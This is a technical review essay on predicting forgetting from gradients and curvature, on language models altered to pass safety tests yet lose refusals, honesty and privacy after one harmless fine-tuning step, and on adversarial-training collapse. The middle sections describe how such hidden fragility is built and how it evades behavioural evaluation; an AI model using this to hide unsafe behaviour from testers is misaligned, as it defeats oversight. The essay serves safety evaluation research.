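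The curvature term is still useful for deciding how to train. When models were compared at the same fine-tuning loss after learning code, pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 for a model pretrained on 192 billion tokens with SAM, compared with 0.5 for the standard method. Watts and colleagues used SAM on a model with a billion weights only during a late phase of 50 billion tokens. This reduced forgetting by 31% after training on mathematics and by 35% after instruction training, but didn't help after training on music data.

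Local forecasts may also work best where there is little forgetting to predict. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) varied how much a network's internal features change during training. They found little forgetting when the features barely changed, which is also when the network's output is almost linear in its weights. Past a certain amount of feature change, forgetting rose sharply.

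### Forecasts made at every step

A first-order forecast that fails at the starting weights can do much better if a developer recomputes it during training. Suppose the damage is S = 50a² and training moves a from 0 to 0.1 in ten equal steps. S rises by 0.5, but the slope at the start is zero, so the initial forecast is zero and the entire rise is second order when measured from the start. If the developer recomputes the slope before each step, the ten linear terms add up to 0.45, and the curvature terms of the individual steps account for the remaining 0.05. With 100 steps, the linear terms would add up to 0.495, so the damage would be almost entirely first order when measured step by step.

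*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* fine-tunes Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, then trains it again on pretraining data so that the fine-tuned behaviour fades. At each step of this second phase, the paper splits the change in the fine-tuning loss into its first- and second-order terms. The experiments also vary concentration, the proportion of fine-tuning data in the fine-tuning mix.

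The curvature term became more important as concentration rose, and the loss became steadily sharper along the direction in which the weights were moving. Curvature could therefore erase the fine-tuned behaviour even when the gradients from the two kinds of data did not conflict. Later training could undo safety fine-tuning on narrow data in this way, without any first-order warning. However, the curvature term can grow and still be smaller than the linear one, and the model is very small by current standards.

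The Pythia study presents its result as support for theories of curvature-driven forgetting, but the result only partly supports the theory of Springer and colleagues. The study measured the curvature of the loss on what the model was forgetting, whereas their theorem depends on the curvature of the training loss, which bends the path that training takes. A split recomputed at every step cannot isolate that bend because each new update already includes it.

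*A Step Towards Forgetting* reports a case in which first-order effects were much larger. The researchers trained small Pythia, SmolLM2 and Qwen models to classify sentences by sentiment, then news stories by topic. For a sample of updates, they followed the gradient along the whole step to separate the linear term from the rest. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 sample, 19 updates raised the old loss by more than 0.05, enough to make a correct answer about 5% less likely. The linear term accounted for most of the damage in 17, and curvature made the other two substantially worse.

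Nine of the 96 updates in the sample failed the numerical checks and were left out. If sharp curvature makes an update harder to integrate, those nine may include some of the worst cases for a linear forecast. In a separate experiment with an OLMo model, one step would have passed a first-order check because the old loss was forecast to fall by 0.130, but the loss rose by 0.288.

Small errors can also add up. In one Pythia run, the linear terms summed over 128 steps predicted that the old answers would become more probable, with their loss falling by 0.464. The loss actually rose by 0.136.

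A per-step check also has to use the update that the optimiser actually applies. The models were trained with Adam, which keeps a running average of past gradients. At the setting used, the current gradient makes up only a tenth of the new average. In all 13 runs that the researchers replayed, the current gradients tended to preserve the probability of the old answers, while the past gradients stored in the average reduced it. In one Qwen run, the current gradients contributed −2.7 to the loss and the stored ones +11.2. A check that compared only the current gradients of the two tasks would have predicted less forgetting when there was a great deal more.

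### What happens when the tasks change places

Another way to detect interference is to ask whether the order of training matters. Let g₁ and H₁ be the gradient and Hessian of the old task's loss at weights θ, and g₂ and H₂ those of the new task's loss. A step on the old task with learning rate η moves the weights to θ − ηg₁. At that point, the new task's gradient is approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁, so a second step, on the new task, gives

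θ₁₂ ≈ θ − ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₂g₁.

Taking the steps in the opposite order gives

θ₂₁ ≈ θ − ηg₂ − ηg₁ + η²H₁g₂.

The first-order terms are the same, so they cancel when we subtract:

θ₁₂ − θ₂₁ = η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂) + terms of order η³.

The expression in brackets is the Lie bracket of the two tasks' downhill directions. It is zero if training on the tasks in either sequence gives the same result to second order.

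For example, suppose that at the current weights (1, 1),

H₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 1]], g₁ = (4, 1),
H₂ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], g₂ = (1, 2).

Then H₂g₁ = (9, 6) and H₁g₂ = (4, 2), so the bracket is (5, 4). With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts a difference of (0.05, 0.04). The prediction is exact if both losses are quadratic. Training on the old task first leads to (0.59, 0.76), and training on the new task first leads to (0.54, 0.72). If the old task's minimum is at the origin with a loss of zero, its final loss is 0.985 when it is trained first and 0.842 when it is trained second.

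Once the model has fully learned the old task, g₁ is zero and the bracket reduces to −H₁g₂. This Hessian-vector product measures how quickly the old loss develops a slope as the weights move along the new task's gradient. A first-order check at the same point would predict no change in the old loss.

### An early warning without the old data

In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) tested whether the bracket can predict forgetting when the old data is no longer available. After a small network learned one task, Kwapong stored its weights, the task's gradient, and the 20 sharpest directions of its Hessian with their curvatures. Kwapong then used this summary to estimate the length of the bracket during the first 20 steps of training on the next task, which lasted about 370 to 470 steps.

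The tasks came from standard image collections, each divided into five pairs of classes. In one setting, every task had its own pair of outputs, and forgetting was slow, with an average accuracy loss of about 1% when the network had learned the old task well. In the other, all tasks shared the same two outputs, and forgetting was fast.

Kwapong compared the bracket with two other signals that need no old data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) multiplies each weight's squared movement by an estimate of that weight's importance to the old task, then sums the results. The Taylor estimate adds the linear and curvature terms calculated from the stored summary. Kwapong also compared the bracket with retesting, which measures the change in loss directly on the old data.

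The table gives the rank correlation between each signal and forgetting at the end of training. A value of 1 means the signal ranks all the runs in the same order as their forgetting. CIFAR features are outputs of a fixed, pretrained image network. The CIFAR CNN learned from raw pixels and reached only 78% accuracy on its tasks.

| Setting | Bracket | EWC | Taylor | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
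| MNIST, slow | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Fashion-MNIST, slow | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR features, slow | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR CNN, slow | −0.12 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| MNIST, fast | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fast | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR features, fast | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR CNN, fast | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

For slow forgetting of well-learned tasks, the bracket did better than the other data-free signals and at least as well as retesting. Kwapong's likely explanation is that hardly any forgetting has happened after 20 steps, so the change in loss is small compared with the noise, while the rate that the bracket measures is already visible. All three data-free signals use some form of second-order information, so the bracket's advantage does not come simply from using curvature instead of slopes.

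When forgetting was fast, the weights soon moved far from the point the summary described, and storing 50 or 100 directions instead of 20 hardly helped. The bracket computed from the old data at the current weights still predicted forgetting well on MNIST and CIFAR features, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.81, so the problem there was the outdated summary.

The CNN failed for a different reason. In the slow setting, its old task's gradient was still 94% as long as the new task's, compared with 4% to 7% for the well-learned tasks. The linear term, which measures movement along the old task's remaining slope, accounted for 57% of the estimated damage, and the bracket does not include it. When the network used pretrained features and learned the same images well, the correlation in the slow setting rose from −0.12 to 0.76.

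The summary also became outdated over longer task sequences. With five tasks in a row and slow forgetting, the Taylor estimate predicted better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while the bracket still predicted better on CIFAR features.

These are rankings, so a developer can't use them to decide what value of the bracket is low enough to be safe. Kwapong also used networks with fewer than 300,000 weights and trained them with plain gradient descent, which lacks the stored gradients that mattered so much under Adam. Even the summary requires 22 numbers per weight, or 154 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion weights.

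### Predicting forgotten answers from gradients

A first-order predictor can be useful when the loss on the old task still has a nonzero gradient. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen and LLaMA models a set of questions, then trained them on the ones they had answered wrongly. For each question a model had answered correctly, they computed the inner product of that question's gradient and the gradient of the training questions. As in gradient matching, the sign of this product gives a first-order forecast, and a negative value predicts forgetting.

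They ranked the questions with negative products and compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B forgot 36.0% of the first group and 0.9% of the second. On ARC-C, a set of science questions, LLaMA-3.2-1B forgot all of the first group and 6.6% of the second. The method barely worked for LLaMA-3.2-3B on medical questions, where the model forgot 12.6% of the first group and 11.1% of the second.

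This is consistent with the failure of first-order forecasts at a minimum of the loss, because a model can answer a question correctly while giving the right answer a probability of only 60%, which leaves a substantial gradient. But any change to the weights can also overturn such an answer more easily than a confident one. The most negative group may therefore contain many questions about which the model was unsure, which may partly explain the predictor's success. Comparing the predictor with a ranking by the model's confidence would show how much the direction of the gradient adds.

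Yang and colleagues also turned the predictor into a training rule. It freezes every weight for which the slopes of the old and new losses have opposite signs, so that, to first order, no change to a remaining weight increases the old loss. Ordinary fine-tuning made Qwen2.5-7B forget 193 MMLU questions, or 17.5% of those it had answered correctly. With the rule, and with all those questions available for computing the gradients, it forgot none and learned 189 new ones instead of 127.

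Like gradient projection, the rule gives no protection on a first step from an exact minimum of the old loss, because every slope there is zero, so the rule freezes nothing.

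## Models that pass every behavioural test and fail after one training step

Unlike the forecasts of forgetting, behavioural tests don't use a model's weights or gradients. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no behavioural test can certify that a model will still be safe after an update, even if the tester can ask unlimited questions.

The proof relies on the fact that two networks can compute the same function with different weights. For example, a network with two weights can have the output f(x) = w₂w₁x. A balanced version has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and a lopsided version has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both return x for every input x, so a tester who sees only their outputs can't tell them apart.

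We then train each network for one step to output 0.9 on the input 1, with a step size of 0.1 and the loss ½(f − y)², where f is the output and y is the target. Both networks output 1 before the step, so the error f − y is 0.1. The slope of the loss for each weight is the error times the other weight.

| | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before (w₁, w₂) | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output before | 1 | 1 |
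| Gradient | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.01, 1) |
| Weights after | (0.99, 0.99) | (9.999, 0) |
| Output after | 0.98 | 0 |

The balanced network's output moves a fifth of the way to the target, while the lopsided network's output overshoots the target and lands at zero. If any output below 0.5 counts as unsafe, the same training step leaves the balanced network safe and makes the lopsided one unsafe. Any behavioural test run before the step must give the same result for both networks, so it is wrong about one of them.

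In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number changes the gradient and the Hessian but not the function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues had already proved this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). As *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) points out, each hidden unit can have its own multiplier, so a large network has very many versions that compute the same function.

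Dinh and colleagues challenged the idea that flat minima explain why networks do well on new data. They showed that rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily high without changing any predictions. If the target in the example were 1 instead of 0.9, both networks would be at a minimum of the loss, with a largest curvature of 2 for the balanced network and 100.01 for the lopsided one. We can therefore learn little from curvature about how a model behaves now. It still matters for updates, because training changes the function only by changing the weights.

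### What the theorem covers

Bakman and colleagues start with a set of forbidden pairs, each an input and an output that the model must not give for it. A model passes the behavioural test if it produces none of these pairs. It is robust to a given update dataset if it still produces none after one gradient step of any size on that data.

Suppose the forbidden output for the input 1 is −1. Both networks pass the test before training. After a step of size α, the balanced network outputs (1 − 0.1α)², which is never negative, so it is robust. The lopsided network reaches −1 at a step size of about 0.2.

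The theorem extends this to any non-empty set of forbidden pairs and any non-empty update dataset, harmless or not, under mild conditions. The proof treats the last linear layer of a network as a product of two matrices, W₂W₁, and inserts an invertible matrix A and its inverse between them:

W₂W₁ = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁).

The function stays the same, but the gradients depend on A. Let x̄ be the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it, and let S = AAᵀ. After one step of size η, the output for an input x₀ is

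f⁺(x₀) = f(x₀) − η[(x̄ᵀx₀)W₂SW₂ᵀ + x̄ᵀW₁ᵀS⁻¹W₁x₀] + η²(x̄ᵀW₁ᵀW₂ᵀ)(x̄ᵀx₀).

A suitable choice of S can give the expression in square brackets any value, so a single step can move the output for x₀ to any number. This requires at least two hidden units. With only one, as in the example above, rescaling can make the output fall further but can't make it rise. At least one training error must also be nonzero, since otherwise the gradient would be zero.

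The proof covers a squared loss, a single numerical output and a plain gradient step that changes only the last two matrices. Bakman and colleagues say the construction extends to other losses. They don't discuss optimisers such as Adam, but Adam wouldn't remove the problem in the two-weight example. After one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.1, the balanced network would output 0.81 and the lopsided one would output 0.

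The theorem shows that for a safe model, there is another model with the same outputs that fails after one training step. It doesn't show that any particular model is this fragile, or that training is likely to produce one that is. It also applies only to tests run before the update. A developer can still test the updated model, with the usual limits of testing on chosen inputs.

### Why a first-order check can see the difference

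In the formula for f⁺(x₀), the matrix S appears only in the terms linear in η. The η² term depends on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every twin. After one step, two twins therefore differ only at first order in η.

For the two-weight networks, the gradient-based forecast of the change in output is −0.02 for the balanced version and −1.0001 for the lopsided one. The actual changes are −0.0199 and −1. A first-order check is therefore almost exact in a case that no behavioural test can detect, although it fails completely at an exact minimum of the safety loss.

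However, the tester must know both the update data and the input at risk. For example, suppose an ordinary network and an altered one both take a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and return x₁. Each has two hidden units. The first passes x₁ to the output. The second computes x₂ in the ordinary network and 10x₂ in the altered one, but its outgoing weight is zero in both, so it doesn't affect the output until training changes that weight. The table shows the outputs before and after one training step of size 0.1 with a target of 0.9.

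| Training input | Tested input | Ordinary network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 → 0.98 | 1 → 0.98 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 → −0.02 | 0 → −1.01 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The first-order forecast is correct to within 0.0001 in every row. But a tester will find no difference between the networks if they compute the forecast only for the input (1, 0), or if they expect training on (1, 0) when the developer will use (1, 1). The overlap that Awasthi and colleagues used to predict side effects is zero in the last row.

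A tester who knows which input is at risk but not the update data can still get a warning from the length of the output's gradient. This limits the first-order effect of a step of any given length. For the input (0, 1), the gradient's length is 1.4 in the ordinary network and 10.0 in the altered one. The larger value shows that some training step could have an unusually large effect, but not whether the planned step will.

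Someone with access to the weights can also easily undo this construction by multiplying W₂ and W₁ into a single matrix, which computes the same function and can't contain a hidden A. That wouldn't necessarily repair a language model that someone had made fragile in a different way.

Some evidence suggests that first-order forecasts of safety work in language models for small updates. *ASCENT* (2026) reports strong agreement between predicted and measured safety changes in two ordinary models, though less for larger changes. Bakman and colleagues didn't try such a forecast on their altered language models. After one training step, those models go from refusing most harmful requests to answering most of them, so the nearly exact result for linear networks may not carry over.

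### Two altered language models

Bakman and colleagues altered two chat models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, so that they would pass ordinary safety tests but fail them after an update. They then gave the original and altered models one gradient step, with a step size of 0.0001, on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, Dolly or the GSM8K mathematics problems.

The table gives the share of safe answers on AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful instructions. A separate model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged whether each answer was safe. "Alpaca, familiar" refers to the 32 examples that Bakman and colleagues used when altering the models, and "Alpaca, unseen" refers to different examples from the same dataset.

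| Data for the single step | Llama, original | Llama, altered | Mistral, original | Mistral, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the step) | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.948 |
| Alpaca, familiar | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.809 | 0.044 |
| Alpaca, unseen | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.851 | 0.232 |
| Dolly | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.788 | 0.080 |
| GSM8K | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.786 | 0.853 |

Before the training step, the altered Llama scored slightly below the original, but the altered Mistral scored well above its original. A tester choosing between the two Mistral models on this benchmark would have picked the altered one.

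The damage was smaller on two other sets of requests. After one training step on the familiar Alpaca examples, the altered Llama's share of safe answers fell from 0.929 to 0.543 on Aegis2.0 and from 0.947 to 0.427 on HarmfulQA. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave similar results.

Bakman and colleagues found the same pattern in honesty and privacy. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the altered Llama's accuracy dropped from 54.9% to 6.2% after a step on the familiar examples, while the original model's accuracy hardly changed. The privacy test used facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The altered Llama's score on these facts rose from 0 to 1, meaning it recovered them. Its scores on questions about real authors and the world stayed almost the same, so the step hadn't simply broken the model.

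The altered models' outputs differ slightly from the originals' even before the training step, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, and a broader behavioural test might reveal a problem. Bakman and colleagues accept this, but argue that someone who alters a model could prepare it for any fixed benchmark. The experiments show that a fragile model can pass the standard tests, but the proof that no behavioural test could expose it covers only models whose outputs are identical to the originals'.

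### The one-step retraining test

A tester with access to the weights can look for this fragility by copying the model, training the copy for one step and running the safety tests again. Unlike a first-order forecast, this includes every higher-order effect of the step. The model has to generate new answers, but the tester doesn't need to compute a gradient for each harmful request.

The result depends heavily on the training data. A tester who trained the altered Llama on unseen Alpaca examples would see its AdvBench score fall from 0.954 to 0.094 and reject the model. With mathematics problems, the score would fall only to 0.923, and the model would probably pass.

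The result also depends on which behaviour the tester measures, because a step on one dataset can expose one hidden failure but not another in the same family of models. A step on Dolly examples made the altered Llama answer harmful requests and reveal the forgotten facts, but its TriviaQA accuracy fell only from 54.9% to 52.6%. In the altered Mistral, the same kind of step reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 18.5%, but raised the privacy score only from 0 to 0.175.

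A developer about to fine-tune a model can run the test on the planned training data, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't, because anyone who downloads the weights may train them on different data. Testing several datasets would improve the chance of detection, but passing on all of them wouldn't certify the model for a dataset that wasn't tested.

Bakman and colleagues also varied the step size, preparing a separate version of each model for each size. The figures are again the share of AdvBench answers that were safe, before and after a step on the familiar Alpaca examples.

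| Step size | Altered Llama | Altered Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 → 0.03 | 0.98 → 0.03 |
| 0.0001 | 0.95 → 0.09 | 0.95 → 0.04 |
| 0.00001 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.46 → 0.43 |

At the smallest step size, the attempt to produce a model that hid the problem failed. Both versions already did badly before the step, and the step made little difference. The two-weight example suggests why small steps are harder to exploit. With an error of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, a large weight of 10 is enough to bring the output to zero. With a step size of 0.00001, the large weight would have to be about 1,000 and the small one about 0.001. This is only an analogy, because the language models were not simply rescaled networks. A better method might also succeed at the smallest step size.

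A tester can find the failure without matching the step size exactly. The version of Llama prepared for steps of 0.0001 failed at all ten sizes tested between 0.0001 and 0.001, with AdvBench scores of 0.025 to 0.085. It also stayed unsafe through longer training, scoring 0.317 after 200 steps on unseen Alpaca examples. But Bakman and colleagues don't report results for this version at smaller steps, where a test could miss the failure.

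Training on mathematics can trigger a hidden failure, despite the earlier mild result. In versions prepared for steps of 0.001, one step on mathematics problems raised the average harmfulness of AdvBench answers from 1.03 to 4.85 for the altered Llama and from 1.12 to 4.27 for the altered Mistral. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. These were different versions from the ones that had mostly survived the smaller step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size.

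### How much a model can hide

In a second theorem, Bakman and colleagues show that, under conditions similar to those of the first, a single update can activate up to h − 1 chosen forbidden pairs, where h is the number of hidden units in the layer between W₁ and W₂. A layer with 4,096 units could hide 4,095 such pairs.

The full paper describes the number of pairs as growing linearly with the number of hidden parameters, but the proof gives linear growth in the width of the layer. To set the outputs for m independent inputs, the construction uses at least m + 1 hidden units, each receiving at least m numbers. That takes more than m² weights, so the number of pairs grows only with the square root of the number of weights in these layers, though it can still become very large.

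To measure how much a language model can hide, Bakman and colleagues used random sequences instead of harmful answers, because some real answers are easier to learn than others. They added LoRA matrices of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16 to Llama-3.2-3B, with a higher rank giving more trainable weights. A sequence counted as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 0.1 before one training step on 32 Alpaca examples and at least 0.9 afterwards. The largest number of sequences the model could hide rose roughly in proportion to the rank.

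The paper's abstract describes this as an increase with model scale, but the experiment varied the size of the added matrices in a single model. Larger models have more room for such matrices, so the claim is plausible, but comparing models of different sizes would test it more directly. The experiment also measures how much a model can memorise and conceal, which may not match the range of harmful behaviour it can hide.

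### Whether ordinary training produces such models

Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces models like these, but they think such an extreme case is probably unlikely to arise by accident. Their results for the original models support this view at a step size of 0.0001, where one step barely changed the Llama scores and lowered Mistral's AdvBench score by at most 0.066.

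However, the unaltered Mistral's average harmfulness score on AdvBench rose from 1.62 to 4.24 after a step of size 0.001 on Dolly examples. Bakman and colleagues say that the model degenerates at this step size, so the score may partly reflect broken outputs rather than useful harmful answers.

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) altered three small chat models to have a similar hidden weakness but still match the originals on standard safety tests. When trained on harmful answers, the altered models complied with at least 80% of harmful requests by the fifth step, which was the first one checked. The originals took between 10 and 25 steps on average to reach that level. Jiang and colleagues found no large hidden weakness of this kind in four released models that still had their safety training, but they describe this as a small survey and make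 no claim about how common such models are.

Milder fragility also arises unintentionally. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer ordinary pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to later updates. Guo and colleagues' unaltered Llama model lost most of its refusals within 25 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data, and behavioural tests before training did not reveal this fragility either. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), there are still no reliable certificates that an aligned model will remain aligned after fine-tuning.

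## Adversarial training checked with a one-step attack

Computer vision researchers have long used first-order checks to predict the effect of changing an image rather than the weights. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Adversarial training makes a model more robust by training it on such examples. Many developers produce them with a fast first-order method, so the training rewards a model for passing the first-order check.

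### One-step and multi-step attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and let ε be the largest permitted change to any number in the input. FGSM adds

δ = ε sign(g),

which moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. To first order, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the sizes of the slopes, and no other permitted change does more. Small slopes add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so with ε = 8/255 and an average slope of 0.01, the predicted rise is about 0.96.

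Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, reporting that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many of the linear pieces that make up a network, typically more than a path in a random direction does. Crossing many pieces doesn't by itself make a first-order forecast inaccurate, since neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes.

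*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard test. PGD takes several smaller FGSM steps, recomputing the gradient before each one and pulling the input back whenever a step goes beyond ε.

Suppose the input is a single number that an attacker can change by up to 1, and the loss after a change of δ is

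ℓ(δ) = 0.6 + 0.48δ − δ³.

The model chooses between two labels, so it is wrong when the loss exceeds 0.693, where the correct label's probability drops below one half. At the original input the slope is 0.48, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the first-order estimate of the loss is 1.08. The actual loss there is 0.08, so the model assigns the correct label a higher probability than it did at the original input. PGD with steps of 0.2 moves to δ = 0.2 and then to δ = 0.4, where it stops because the slope is zero. The loss there is 0.728, so PGD finds an error that FGSM misses. The highest loss is 1.12, at δ = −1, which neither attack reaches from this starting point.

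### The collapse

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images of handwritten digits and reduced its error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that models trained this way can classify FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can reveal the label. The paper therefore advises against evaluating robustness with FGSM.

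In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the underlying failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained networks with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested the networks with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts.

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
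| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Accuracy on ordinary images does not show which models have collapsed. PGD training avoided collapse but took 69 minutes, compared with about 12 for FGSM.

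*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks a similar run on the same dataset with the same ε. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. A developer who compared the two attacks earlier in training would have found that FGSM closely approximated PGD, and would have had good reason to rely on it.

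The problem isn't peculiar to FGSM, since *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a different one-step attack.

### Why the gradient stops pointing to the worst input

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that FGSM training can reach a low loss in two ways. The model may become robust, so that no nearby input has a high loss. Or the loss around each input may become so strongly curved that the linear approximation fails and FGSM no longer finds the harmful inputs. A low training loss doesn't show which of these has happened.

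The approximation's failure is an example of gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines as a network's gradients not being useful for finding adversarial examples. The one-number loss above shows gradient masking because its slope points away from the worst input.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion detect the change with a measure of local linearity:

A = average of cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x+η)).

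Both gradients are with respect to the input, and the average is over inputs x and random perturbations η within the limit ε. A is 1 if the loss is linear around each input and close to 0 if nearby gradients are nearly orthogonal. When the input is a single number, the cosine is 1 if the two slopes have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. In the example, the slope is positive for δ between −0.4 and 0.4, which is 40% of the range, so A = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

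In the CIFAR-10 run, A fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and accuracy under PGD fell at the same time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with one layer and only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised A from 0.08 to 0.71, so a small part of a network can break the linear approximation.

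Wong and colleagues had attributed the success of random starts to the greater variety of training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a simpler explanation, that a random start shortens the average perturbation and so makes the linear approximation more accurate. With early stopping, shortening the FGSM step to 7/255 and using no randomness gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts and early stopping. Random starts extended the range in which training worked only from ε = 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero.

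Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a multiple of 1 − A to the training loss. Since 1 − A is 0 for a linear loss and 1.2 for the one in the example, this penalizes a network that defeats FGSM by bending the loss. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255 on CIFAR-10. Training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone, because the penalty requires differentiating the input gradients with respect to the weights.

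GradAlign therefore uses second-order information to keep a first-order attack accurate. It doesn't certify robustness, because A is an average over random perturbations and can be high even if the loss has a narrow peak near some inputs.

### Newer work on causes

Some FGSM images have a lower loss than the originals, as at δ = 1 in the example. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these abnormal adversarial examples. A few of them appear before the collapse, and the paper's method prevents the collapse by penalising them.

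Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the distortion to perturbations of a fixed size. In their experiments, a collapsed model resisted FGSM at some sizes and failed badly at others, including some smaller than the size used in training. Their method, SORA, estimates the curvature from gradients that training already computes, and takes shorter steps where the loss is more curved. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, models trained with SORA had 35.5% accuracy under a strong collection of attacks, compared with 1.9% for each of two earlier remedies.

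Teymourian and colleagues also credit variety in the perturbations, but their results suggest that the choice of step size contributes more. Removing the random variation reduced accuracy under PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the curvature-based step size reduced it to 17.2%. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that the accuracy of the linear approximation matters more than variety.

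*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. On this account, the model learns to recognise a pattern in the perturbation instead of the image's content. That would also explain why FGSM images can be easier to classify than ordinary ones.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) links the collapse to weight updates. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of them that stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. Because even the exact training loss barely changes, adding curvature terms to a forecast of it wouldn't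 reveal the damage, and the safety loss has to measure robustness itself.

The 7.5% figure may understate how much the training loss changed. Pan trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class below 1. At Pan's setting, the loss can't fall below about 1.44, and guessing uniformly among ten classes gives 2.30. If the measured loss included the smoothing, a 7.5% change from 1.9 would be 0.14, or about a sixth of the range between 1.44 and 2.30.

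Pan argues that the weights drift because the training loss does almost nothing to bring them back. This explains why training doesn't undo the damage, but not why the weights move in that direction to begin with. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs, which seems too regular for random drift. Pan accepts that the drift in ordinary FGSM training has a consistent direction.

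### Early warning and recovery

Teymourian and colleagues' warning signal, PertAlign, is the cosine between the gradient that produces the attack and the gradient at the attacked image. Training computes both anyway, so the signal costs almost nothing. For a short step of size α along v, they show that

1 − PertAlign ≈ ½α²‖h⊥‖²,

where h⊥ is the part of Hv/‖g‖ at right angles to g, and H is the Hessian with respect to the input. In one run, the signal began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. PertAlign compares gradients at only two points, however, so it can miss a loss that rises, falls and rises again between them.

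Pan found a longer warning period by comparing the direction of the training attack with that of PGD. The cosine similarity between the two fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. A developer who checks only once per epoch could miss this decline.

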